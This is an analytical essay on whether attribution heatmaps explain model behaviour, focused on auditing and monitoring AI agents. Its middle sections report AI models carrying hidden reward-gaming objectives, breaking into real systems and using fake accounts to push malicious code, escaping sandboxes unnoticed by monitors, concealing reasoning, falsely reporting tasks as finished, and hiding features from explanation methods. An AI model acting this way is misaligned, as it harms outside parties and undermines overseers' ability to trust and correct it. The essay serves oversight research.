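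One of his examples concerns vampire bats, which feed blood to hungry neighbours. Game theory explains how this habit could have evolved, because bats that return favours do better in the long run. The standard model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually and interact only in pairs. No such bats exist, but the assumptions remove genetic mixing and the chance events of small populations, which would otherwise obscure the effect of returning favours.

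Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*. Fleisher describes three ways they help, and argues that LIME's falsehoods help in the same ways. First, they make a model simple enough to follow, and a person could work out LIME's linear formula on paper. Second, they can mark something as irrelevant by giving it an obviously false value of zero. The gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, and LIME greys out parts of a photograph. Third, they emphasise one causal pattern over others. LIME mainly uses inputs close to the original, which suits someone who can make only small changes.

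These examples refute the third premise, but they don't show that any particular heatmap is more like the gas law than like a plain mistake, and Fleisher doesn't claim they do. He thinks we should judge LIME's models by the evidence for them, as we do other scientific models. He concedes that well-supported uses may be rare at present, since different methods often give conflicting results and some are easy to fool.

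### Useful and deceptive idealisations

Sullivan agrees that an idealisation isn't bad just because it is false, and asks what separates a useful one from a deceptive one. Her example of a deceptive one comes from a model of nitrogen pollution by the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. This assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later had to drop it. The Dutch model distorted what people were arguing about, whereas the gas law distorts something that makes almost no difference to the answer.

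With a gas, physicists can check which kind of idealisation they have by putting the molecular forces back in:

PV = nRT × (1 + B/v + C/v² + …)

Here v is the volume per mole, and B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas v is large, so the corrections almost vanish. At high pressure the corrections are too large to ignore, and physicists use a different law.

The score for the pair of statements allows the same check on the payment agents. Agent f's whole output comes from the pair, and an input heatmap has no entry for pairs, so its heatmap is more like the Dutch model than the gas law. The earlier agent that added fixed amounts for "invoice" and "urgent" has no such interaction, so its heatmap distorts nothing. Fleisher's defence therefore works for some models but not others, and the heatmap alone doesn't show which kind the overseer has.

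Sullivan's test has four stages. The analyst asks what purpose the explanation serves, what kind of idealisation it uses, what rule would show that the idealisation has succeeded, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. An explanation can fail at any stage, or because the stages don't fit together.

For the third stage, Sullivan borrows the philosopher Michael Strevens's idea that a good idealisation keeps whatever made the difference and distorts only the rest. She considers several rules that might test this:

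- **Map:** the explanation gives the same output as the model for every input.
- **Elimination:** the model's decision stays the same if we remove any or all of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- **Probability:** a rule such as one of these holds with a probability above some threshold.

If we read the heatmap (½, ½) as a formula, it is wrong about agent f only when the prompt has just one of the statements. If only 2% of the firm's prompts are like that, the formula agrees with the agent 98% of the time. It would pass a lenient version of the probability rule, but all its errors would be on the prompts that show what deleting a statement does. Sullivan reports that in one comparison of real methods, the best method reached nearly 85% agreement with the model, and LIME was often lower. She doubts that even 80% would support a causal claim, though a probabilistic standard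 might be enough for debugging.

Elimination detects a different fault. The gradient of agent g is (0, 0), which marks both statements as irrelevant, but removing both stops the transfer, so the gradient fails. The heatmap (½, ½) marks neither statement as irrelevant, so it passes for both agents even though it doesn't distinguish them. Sullivan suggests that a method may need to satisfy both map and elimination, and these examples support her suggestion.

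She concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort relevant details as well as irrelevant ones. One remedy is to use several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh conflicting results, and ordinary users might find several explanations more confusing than one. She therefore thinks this remedy may suit only engineers who audit models.

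The fourth stage matters because users of the gas law generally know enough physics to see where it simplifies. They know that molecules interact, and they take the zero to mean that the interaction can be ignored here. Someone looking at a greyed-out part of a photograph usually has no such knowledge of the network. The grey could mean that the network ignored that part, or that the linear formula couldn't represent how the network used it.

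### Whose understanding, and for what

If an idealisation is good or bad only relative to a purpose, then so is an explanation. In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give the audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for a purpose. Someone who can keep food cold with a fridge understands it well enough for everyday use, but not for repairing it. For van Fraassen, the asker's context determines which question is being asked. Nyrup and Robinson add that the context also determines what people must be able to do with the answer.

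They test the definition on a model from a Beijing hospital that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within a year. The model was right in 88% of cases on data from outside the original study. It is about as easy a case for attribution as there could be, because it is a linear function of nine features and its developers estimated how much each feature contributes to the predictions.

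Nyrup and Robinson judge the model highly explainable for neuroscientists looking for research ideas, who can compare its features with earlier findings. But it is not fully explainable for a physician deciding whether to adopt it at a hospital with different patients. Some of its most important features concern the default mode network, a set of brain areas whose activity also varies with factors such as depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty. If the new patients differ in these respects, the predictions could fail. The attribution is correct, but the physician also needs to know why those brain areas predict recovery, and a list of the model's nine contributions does not include that information.

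### From the model to the world

Scientists often want a heatmap to teach them something about nature. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that it can, as long as they treat it as one step in a longer inquiry. In Oh's account, understanding comes from combining the model's behaviour, the explanation method, knowledge of the subject and new measurements, which he calls *mediated understanding*. He also argues that an explanation can be true within stated limits without being completely true, which he calls *bounded factivity*.

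His case study is work by Klein and colleagues on pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors usually concentrate on the beta cells, which make insulin. Attribution maps showed that the best-performing model relied on other cell types and on nerve structures. The maps also led the researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. After adjusting for age, sex and body-mass index, they found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes. Because that finding rests on measured distances, it would hold even if the maps described the model poorly.

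Oh acknowledges that this defence depends on a single case study, gives no measure of how tight the "bounds" must be, and leaves out generative models. It therefore doesn't cover an agent built on a language model.

Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that the outputs of explanation methods can help scientists understand the world, but only if scientists make them testable, as they would any other scientific explanation. In one of their examples, from particle physics, researchers suspected that a network had learned certain physical quantities on its own. Adding those quantities to its data hardly improved its performance, while removing the information about them ruined it. This was good evidence of what the network had learned, though it didn't show how the network stored or used that information.

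They also explain why a reliable finding isn't enough without an explanation. In the eighteenth century James Lind showed that lemons cure scurvy, and from 1797 the British navy gave sailors a daily ration. The cure then failed on and off for more than a century because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody knew why these changes mattered until chemists identified vitamin C.

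Oh later took a more cautious view. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even if the model predicted perfectly and the explanation were perfectly faithful to it, we still wouldn't know how the phenomenon works. Reliability compares the model's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model works the same way as the phenomenon.

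*Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) describes a neural network trained to help triage pneumonia patients. It predicted deaths better than its competitors, but it rated people with asthma as low risk. Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, doctors had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra attention kept many of them alive. A faithful heatmap would show asthma lowering the predicted risk. That would be true of the network and a good guide to what happened at that hospital, but it would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

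Oh and Jin therefore reject what they call the strong reading of such results, that a heatmap reveals how the phenomenon actually works. They accept a weak reading, that it suggests how the phenomenon might work. Even the weak reading needs outside support, such as existing theory or a new experiment, because the heatmap doesn't separate real mechanisms from useful coincidences in the data. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, similarly notes that in data with very many variables, many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same observations.

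The weak reading may still count as understanding. The philosopher Andrés Páez has argued that researchers should aim at understanding rather than explanation, and Boge and Mosig count him among the critics of the word "explanation" in this field. According to Oh and Jin, he treats understanding why something happened as a local form of understanding a subject, and doubts that it has to be strictly true when it involves idealisations. On this view, the diabetes researchers had learned something from their maps before they measured any distances, although they couldn't yet say what causes the disease.

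### Three people look at one heatmap

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan when the applicant's risk score is above 1, and the average score is 0. A heatmap for one refused applicant attributes 0.9 to her being under 25, 0.6 to her debts and 0.3 to a recent change of address, for a total of 1.8. Suppose also that the model just adds such amounts, which is the most favorable case for the heatmap.

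**The applicant** wants to know what to change. She can't change her age, which counts most against her. Reducing her debts to the average would bring her score to 1.2, and she would still be refused. If she also waited until her move was no longer recent, her score would fall to about 0.9 and she would get the loan. The heatmap is useful to her if somebody also tells her the threshold. She still has to consider how these factors are connected in her own life. If she pays off her debts with her savings, and the model also uses savings as an input, her score might not fall.

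Sullivan points out that a message can give good advice here without being a good explanation. A message that mentioned only the debts and the address would be sound advice, but it would conceal that the model had penalised the applicant mainly for her age. Sullivan thinks such a message is acceptable if the lender makes clear that it is advice and not an account of the decision.

A scientist studying why people default on loans notices the change of address in the same heatmap. Perhaps moving house uses up people's savings, or perhaps losing a job makes people both move and default. The model could give the same score in either case, because the correlation is enough for prediction. The scientist now has a hypothesis, and could test it on people who had to move for reasons unrelated to money. If the hypothesis is false, the scientist has lost some research time.

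**An overseer**, in this case a regulator, has to decide whether the lender may go on using the model. The other two could assume that the model adds up its scores, but the regulator has to find out whether it does. Suppose the model also adds 2 to the score of anyone who has ever complained about the lender. This applicant hasn't. If one applicant in 1,000 has, the gap-filling version of SHAP gives her lack of complaints a score of −0.002, which nobody would notice on a coloured chart. That score is correct, and the applicant loses nothing by overlooking it, but a regulator who overlooked it would approve a model that punishes people for complaining.

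### When the model may be hiding something

Judging an explanation relative to its purpose is usually a reason to tolerate simplifications. The heatmap's simplifications are acceptable for the applicant, and for the scientist, who will test the idea anyway. But the same reasoning requires a higher standard for the overseer, who may have no later experiment to catch the mistake and can't assume that the model's faults are easy to see.

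Watson complains that most explanation methods don't estimate how often they are wrong, so nobody can put their results to a *severe test*, an idea he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Passing a test is good evidence for a claim only if the test would very probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. Suppose the claim is that agent g would not have made the transfer without the statement "nobody will check". Confirming that the heatmap's scores add up to the right total doesn't test this claim, because the scores add up whether it is true or false. Deleting the statement and running the agent again is a severe test, and the claim fails because the agent still makes the transfer.

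An example with invented numbers shows how much concealment matters. Suppose that 10% of the models an overseer examines have a serious fault, and that heatmaps look clean for 95% of the sound models and 30% of the faulty ones. Seeing clean heatmaps then lowers the probability of a fault from 10% to about 3.4%. But if the faulty models are good at concealment, their heatmaps might also look clean 95% of the time, and seeing clean heatmaps would then leave the probability at 10%.

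Sullivan reports that Slack and colleagues hid a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, so a model that behaves differently on those inputs can look harmless. An attack designed for LIME did not work against SHAP, which is a reason to use more than one method, but attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

The person presenting a heatmap can choose what to show, so this problem can arise even when the model isn't deceptive. The transfer function produced five different attributions for one output, and each was correct by its own definition. A developer who saw all five could show the regulator the one that looked best. Sullivan calls this selection "explanation hacking". An overseer can guard against it by naming the method, the baseline and the foil before anyone computes a heatmap.

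Watson also thinks that a successful explanation is more like a conversation, and that people treat explanations too much as finished products. Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, likewise describe explaining as an interaction whose quality depends on people's goals and tools as well as on faithfulness. An overseer who sees "nobody will check" highlighted will have further questions that a single heatmap can't answer.

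### Whether this makes explanation subjective

The same heatmap can be a good explanation for the applicant and a bad one for the regulator without explanation being just a matter of taste. Nyrup and Robinson compare this to height. Someone who is 180 centimetres tall is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but once we know which standard applies, we can measure the person against it. Similarly, once we know what the applicant wants to do, we can check whether making the changes suggested by the heatmap would get her the loan, regardless of what she thinks of the heatmap.

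Watson adds that a single question often has two meanings. In his example, a model diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease, although he has no symptoms. Someone who asks "Why this diagnosis?" may want to know about the model or about Jack's body, and the two answers can differ even if the model is never wrong. Watson uses this distinction to settle the dispute over the two versions of SHAP. The gap-filling version suits an audit of the model, and the version that preserves correlations suits research into the world.

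Nyrup and Robinson consider a harder case for their view, adapted from Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's criticism of van Fraassen. A model predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the *only* purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, an account of the stars' positions could count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but they point out that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that giving relatives only a comforting story would be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative.

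This is a weakness of Nyrup and Robinson's definition, since many people would say that the astrological story explains nothing. It makes little difference to an overseer, whose purpose always includes getting the facts about the model right. A developer also can't lower the standard by showing that customers like the heatmaps, because on Nyrup and Robinson's account the relevant purpose is the one at issue when people discuss whether the system is explainable, and the audience may want something else. If a regulator asks whether the lender's model penalizes people who complain, a heatmap that satisfies every applicant can still leave that question unanswered.

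## The questions overseers need answered

A regulator can ask a clear question about a model that does one job, such as whether a lender's model penalises people who complain. Language models that work as agents write code, send messages and spend money, often in situations that nobody listed in advance. Their overseers therefore ask about the models' aims and general patterns of behaviour as well as single decisions.

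### What auditors, reviewers and monitors look for

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden objective, an aim that it acts on but does not disclose when asked. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. The model also exploited others that this training had not covered, so it had learned something more general than those particular exploits.

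Four teams who did not know the objective then carried out an alignment audit, an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. Three could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it. To succeed, a team had to state the objective, which was to do whatever reward models score highly. A team that only noticed chocolate in a recipe for tomato soup would have found a symptom of it.

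In that game, the organisers knew there was something to find, but outside reviewers of a working model don't know whether there is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these models received, and an alignment assessment.

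METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions. Limited capability can reassure overseers without any explanation of a model's behaviour, but that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

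A monitor checks an agent while it works, unlike audits and reviews, which happen from time to time. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and unsanctioned strategies. The monitor is often another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible across the institute's tests of unreleased models. They found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

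In one experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

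### Six questions

Six questions recur in this work. For each, the table gives the explanandum (the fact to be explained), the foil, and the form an answer must take.

| Question | Explanandum | Foil | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a given cue affect this act? | The model did this on this input | It did a specified other thing | What the model would have done without the cue, and how often |
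| Would the model act the same if it seemed to be unobserved? | How the model behaves in a test | Different behaviour in a matching situation that doesn't look like a test | A comparison over many such pairs, with the size and direction of any difference |
| What aim does the behaviour serve? | A pattern of acts across situations | The pattern that another aim, or a simple mistake, would produce | A statement of the aim that predicts acts nobody has yet seen |
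| Does the stated reasoning match the computation? | The output came from the steps the model wrote down | It came from other steps | An account of the internal steps, checked by changing them |
| Which training produced the behaviour? | The model has this tendency | A model with different training lacks it | The data or rewards responsible, checked by training without them |
| Is there a fault nobody has thought to look for? | Searches have found no fault | A search finds one | One example of a fault, or an argument that the searches would very probably have found any |

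An "aim" here can be read as a short description that correctly predicts many different acts. The word implies nothing about experience or intention. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses words such as "believed" of its agents purely as shorthand for observable behaviour.

### Cues and signs of a test

Most of these questions arose from real incidents in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An investigator might ask whether telling Claude it was in a simulation affected the break-ins. To find out, they would need to run the same test many times with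 and without that statement and compare how often Claude goes ahead.

A separate incident took place in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions in nine of 43 runs that were outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

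Newer models behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute over whether the reason was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but they imply different behaviour in ordinary use.

Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and in March METR (2026) had already raised the possibility that it weakened the alignment assessment of an earlier model. But knowing how common it is wouldn't settle whether it weakens an assessment. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes awareness from invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it treats the situation as a test.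 Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scoring the results found that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the published results give little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in what direction.

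A model might be more careful in a test because someone is watching, so the test makes it look safer than it is. It might instead be more reckless because it treats the people it harms as simulated. The test would then exaggerate the danger, provided the model can tell simulated people from real ones.

### Aims and stated reasons

Mythos 5 does not seem to draw that line reliably. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the July test as a simulation and varied it. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a mistaken belief that nobody real was involved can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though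 the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Public debate over such incidents also concerned what they showed about the model's aims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a criticism that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming incidents on the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. The two explanations have different foils, so they are not rivals, as the letter implies they are. The configuration error explains why Claude's actions reached real systems rather than simulated ones. It does not explain what Claude would have done if it had known the systems were real, which depends on its aims.

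Invalid justifications make a monitor's job harder because they look like reasons. An overseer can sometimes check a model's account against facts outside the model. Shapira and colleagues let twenty researchers interact with AI agents for two weeks, and in several cases an agent reported finishing a task when it hadn't. One agent reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible, and anyone could discover this by looking at the files. Checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation is harder, because the relevant facts are inside the model.

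Overseeing models through their written reasoning may also be getting harder. 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. A model that can do this much work without writing it down could leave important steps out of its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

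OpenAI's own research also suggests this. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. They treat both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect written reasoning to become a weaker guide as models grow more capable.

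### Training, and faults nobody has looked for

Some questions are about how a model came to behave as it does. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A model could score well because training aligned it or because training taught it to game the benchmark, so an overseer has to look at the training as well as the score.

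In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) study a smaller version of this problem, which they put as "what did it actually learn?" They fine-tuned a language model on recipes. About 30% of the examples paired a request for a fish dish with a recipe containing a poisonous ingredient, while requests for other dishes got safe recipes. Someone who tested the model only on soups and cakes would find nothing wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński point out that there are too many possible triggers for any fixed set of tests to reliably uncover such behaviour.

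A single poisoned fish recipe proves that a system has a fault, which is why Shapira and colleagues recommend letting people attack a system freely to find faults nobody expected. Safe recipes can't prove that there are no faults, however many the system produces, so the most an overseer can get is an argument that the search was thorough enough to make a missed fault unlikely.

Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows how much work such an argument can take. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up there in August, after staff had begun assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and found no other case as serious. But this search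 was for a known kind of event, and it wouldn't reveal a fault that left no sign of internet access.

### The argument that heatmaps do not explain

For an ordinary input heatmap, these questions lead to the following argument:

1. To explain a model's behaviour for oversight is to answer questions like these six.
2. Most of the questions concern the model's aims, its policy (what it does across many situations), or the internal process behind its outputs.
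3. An input heatmap is a list of scores over the parts of one input, for one output.
4. Such a list does not by itself state an aim, a policy or a process.

It follows that an input heatmap does not by itself answer most of the questions that an explanation for oversight has to answer.

The argument would apply even to a heatmap whose every score was correct by its own definition, so it doesn't depend on the impossibility theorems or on any experiment in which heatmaps did badly. In the auditing game, a correct heatmap for the word "chocolate" could score only the words in the conversation. If the user had only asked for a soup recipe, none of those words would mention reward models. People can reasonably dispute each of the argument's premises, though.

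### Oversight without explanation

Much of oversight involves catching problems rather than explaining them. Taylor and colleagues define a monitorable agent as one that people can catch when it does something undesirable. A smoke alarm can warn of a fire without explaining it, and a firm doesn't need to know how its payment agent works to hold every payment to a new supplier until a person approves it. On this view, the first premise is too strong.

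The objection is right about monitors, and someone who uses a heatmap only as an alarm can also judge it by how often it raises false alarms or misses real problems, without asking whether it explains anything. But overseers also have to decide what to do after an alarm. In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), oversight includes understanding an incident after it has happened. The remedy depends on that understanding. If a misleading sentence in the prompt caused an unauthorised transfer, the firm can rewrite the prompt. If the agent has learned to hide transfers whenever nobody is checking, rewriting the prompt may only change when it hides them.

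The six questions come from work on language models, mostly on agents, so a defender of heatmaps might also object that the selection is biased. The argument based on them doesn't count against using a heatmap to check whether an image classifier relies on the background.

### Questions about the input

The second premise is only that *most* of the questions concern aims, policies or processes, because whether a cue affected an act is a question about the input. Heatmaps address that question directly. A contrastive heatmap with a sensible baseline can point to the sentence that favoured the transfer over asking the user. It still may not show what would happen without that sentence, as with agents f and g, whose heatmaps were identical.

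A defender of heatmaps could argue that how a model behaves when it seems to be unobserved also looks like a question about cues. This works when the sign of a test is a short phrase, such as "this is a test", which a heatmap could highlight. But often the sign isn't a short phrase, and a model may pick up on many small oddities instead.

Suppose a prompt contains 40 of these oddities, such as round numbers and made-up company names, and the agent asks permission if at least 20 are present and otherwise transfers the money. Let the output be 1 for asking and 0 for transferring, and let the baseline have none of the oddities. The 40 features are interchangeable, so Shapley values give each of them 1/40, or 0.025. That is mathematically correct, but a heatmap would show it as a faint tint over the whole prompt. A reader would have to work out that the tinted phrases all make the situation look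 like a test. Deleting any one of them would not change the agent's decision, because 39 would remain.

Even a heatmap that clearly highlighted "this is a test" would cover only one prompt. The overseer wants to know whether the model will also behave well in the situations where people will use it.

### Many heatmaps together

Each heatmap lists scores for one input and one output, but analysts can compute thousands, group the similar ones and look for patterns. If the phrase "nobody will check" scored highly in every unauthorised transfer, that would be a good clue to the agent's policy. Pooling heatmaps has uncovered faults, at least in image classifiers.

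A pool can only reflect the inputs that went into it, however. Take the earlier agent whose trigger phrase appears in only one prompt out of 10,000. The probability that a random sample of 5,000 prompts contains no such prompt is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61

so the analyst would more likely than not see nothing. With 30,000 prompts the probability falls to about 0.05. But once the sample does include the phrase, the agent makes the transfer, and an ordinary log of payments would reveal it without any heatmap. The heatmap's contribution would be to point to the phrase, which could save a lot of time.

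More prompts don't help if the model behaves differently in anything that looks like a test, because then the pool contains only its test behaviour. Someone also has to put the pattern into words. A thousand heatmaps that highlight the names of fish are a strong hint about the poisoned recipes, but a person has to read the recipes and notice what they share before they can say that the model poisons fish dishes.

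### Evidence and explanation

A heatmap could be very useful for reaching an answer without being one. Evidence makes an answer more or less probable, whereas a true explanation is the answer. A fingerprint on a window, for example, isn't an explanation of a break-in, but it can help a detective find out who did it and why.

Suppose an auditor in the hidden-objective game sees chocolate in a soup recipe. The model may have added it because the user mentioned liking sweet food, or it may add chocolate to recipes whatever the user writes. The auditor thinks these explanations are equally likely. The heatmap gives the user's remark a score near zero. If heatmaps look like this 80% of the time when the remark is irrelevant and 20% of the time when it matters, the odds that the remark is irrelevant increase by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

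These numbers are invented, and the calculation works only if someone knows the real values roughly. The heatmap looks the same for agents f and g, so the factor is 1 and the auditor learns nothing. The auditor's list also leaves out the true explanation, because neither possibility mentions reward models. The heatmap can shift the auditor's belief between the listed explanations, but it cannot add the missing one.

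A more awkward objection to the fourth premise is that hardly anything reveals an aim "by itself". Someone has to interpret even a transcript or a measurement of a model's internal activity. If this is a failing, heatmaps share it with most of the evidence that overseers use.

That seems right, and it limits what the argument can show. Some methods produce answers in the required form, but those answers may be false. Kutsyk and Zieliński train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour in plain English. One of their target answers is "I switch to writing my responses in French rather than English", which even includes a foil. Their method detected all seven hidden behaviours they planted. An earlier method of the same kind, called Introspection Adapters, ranged from near-perfect to useless on the same models. Where it found almost nothing, more than 95% of its reports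 described behaviours that the models didn't have.

An overseer would be better off with a vague but broadly correct heatmap than with a clear but false sentence. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the successful method only on fine-tuned versions of one fairly small model, and it requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. So the argument shows that someone given a heatmap still has to work out the explanation, and experiments are needed to find out how much the heatmap helps them.

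### Attribution as a tool for triage

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research into the internal mechanisms of neural networks, takes a position between the critics and the defenders. It describes attribution as helpful for choosing which cases deserve closer attention and for the early stages of an audit, but insufficient for explaining a model's internal computation.

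They want such explanations because of what they call the interpretability gap, the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They argue that safety methods based only on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while its real aims differ. They also warn that a partial or incorrect understanding of a model's mechanisms can create false confidence, so they don't claim that looking inside the model solves every problem with heatmaps.

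This division of labour fits the six questions fairly well. A heatmap can suggest which cue to remove from a prompt before running the agent again. It might also show that something about fish deserves a closer look. It is much less suited to checking whether written reasoning matches the computation, because it scores words in the input and that check concerns the steps between input and output.

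Triage is still demanding, and it matters whether people use heatmaps to decide what to read first or what to skip entirely. Suppose a reviewer is working through some of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's filter flagged. If a heatmap highlights the wrong passage, the reviewer loses a few minutes and then reads the rest of the transcript. But if the reviewer's software discards every transcript with an unremarkable heatmap, nobody reads those transcripts at all. A tool that missed a quarter of serious cases would on average have discarded one of the four known incidents, and its users would have had no reason to go back and look for it.

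## Whether heatmaps have revealed hidden faults

Heatmaps are useful for triage only if they sometimes lead people to faults nobody had suspected. They have done this for image classifiers, and the best-known case involves photographs of horses.

### A tag in the corner

For years, researchers compared image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) used it to examine a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. Fisher vectors are an older technique that turns the small patches of an image into a statistical summary, which is then fed to a simple classifier. Both recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

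The heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) showed the network's high scores on the horse. Almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's high scores were in the bottom-left corner, where a careful look at the photograph revealed a copyright tag.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse photographs had a similar tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. They compare the classifier to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

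The heatmap showed the researchers only where to look. They had to recognise the marks there as a tag, find out that such tags appeared mainly on horse pictures, and judge that a tag should not count as evidence of a horse. Their evidence that the classifier relied on the tag came from running the classifier on altered pictures. The heatmap was still valuable, because the tags had been in the photographs for almost a decade without anyone remarking on them.

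The tag was also easier to find because it was common. Someone who looked at heatmaps for ten random horse photographs would have had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one with a tag.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Looking at heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to sort thousands of them, called Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy. The analyst computes an LRP heatmap for every picture of interest, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and shape, and measures how similar each pair is. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a standard formula for the similarity:

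sᵢⱼ = exp( −‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are two heatmaps written as rows of numbers, ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between them, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose we shrink each heatmap to two numbers, one for the corner and one for the centre, and set σ to 0.5. The heatmaps (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) both concentrate on the corner, and their similarity is 0.96. The similarity between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which concentrates on the centre, is 0.02.

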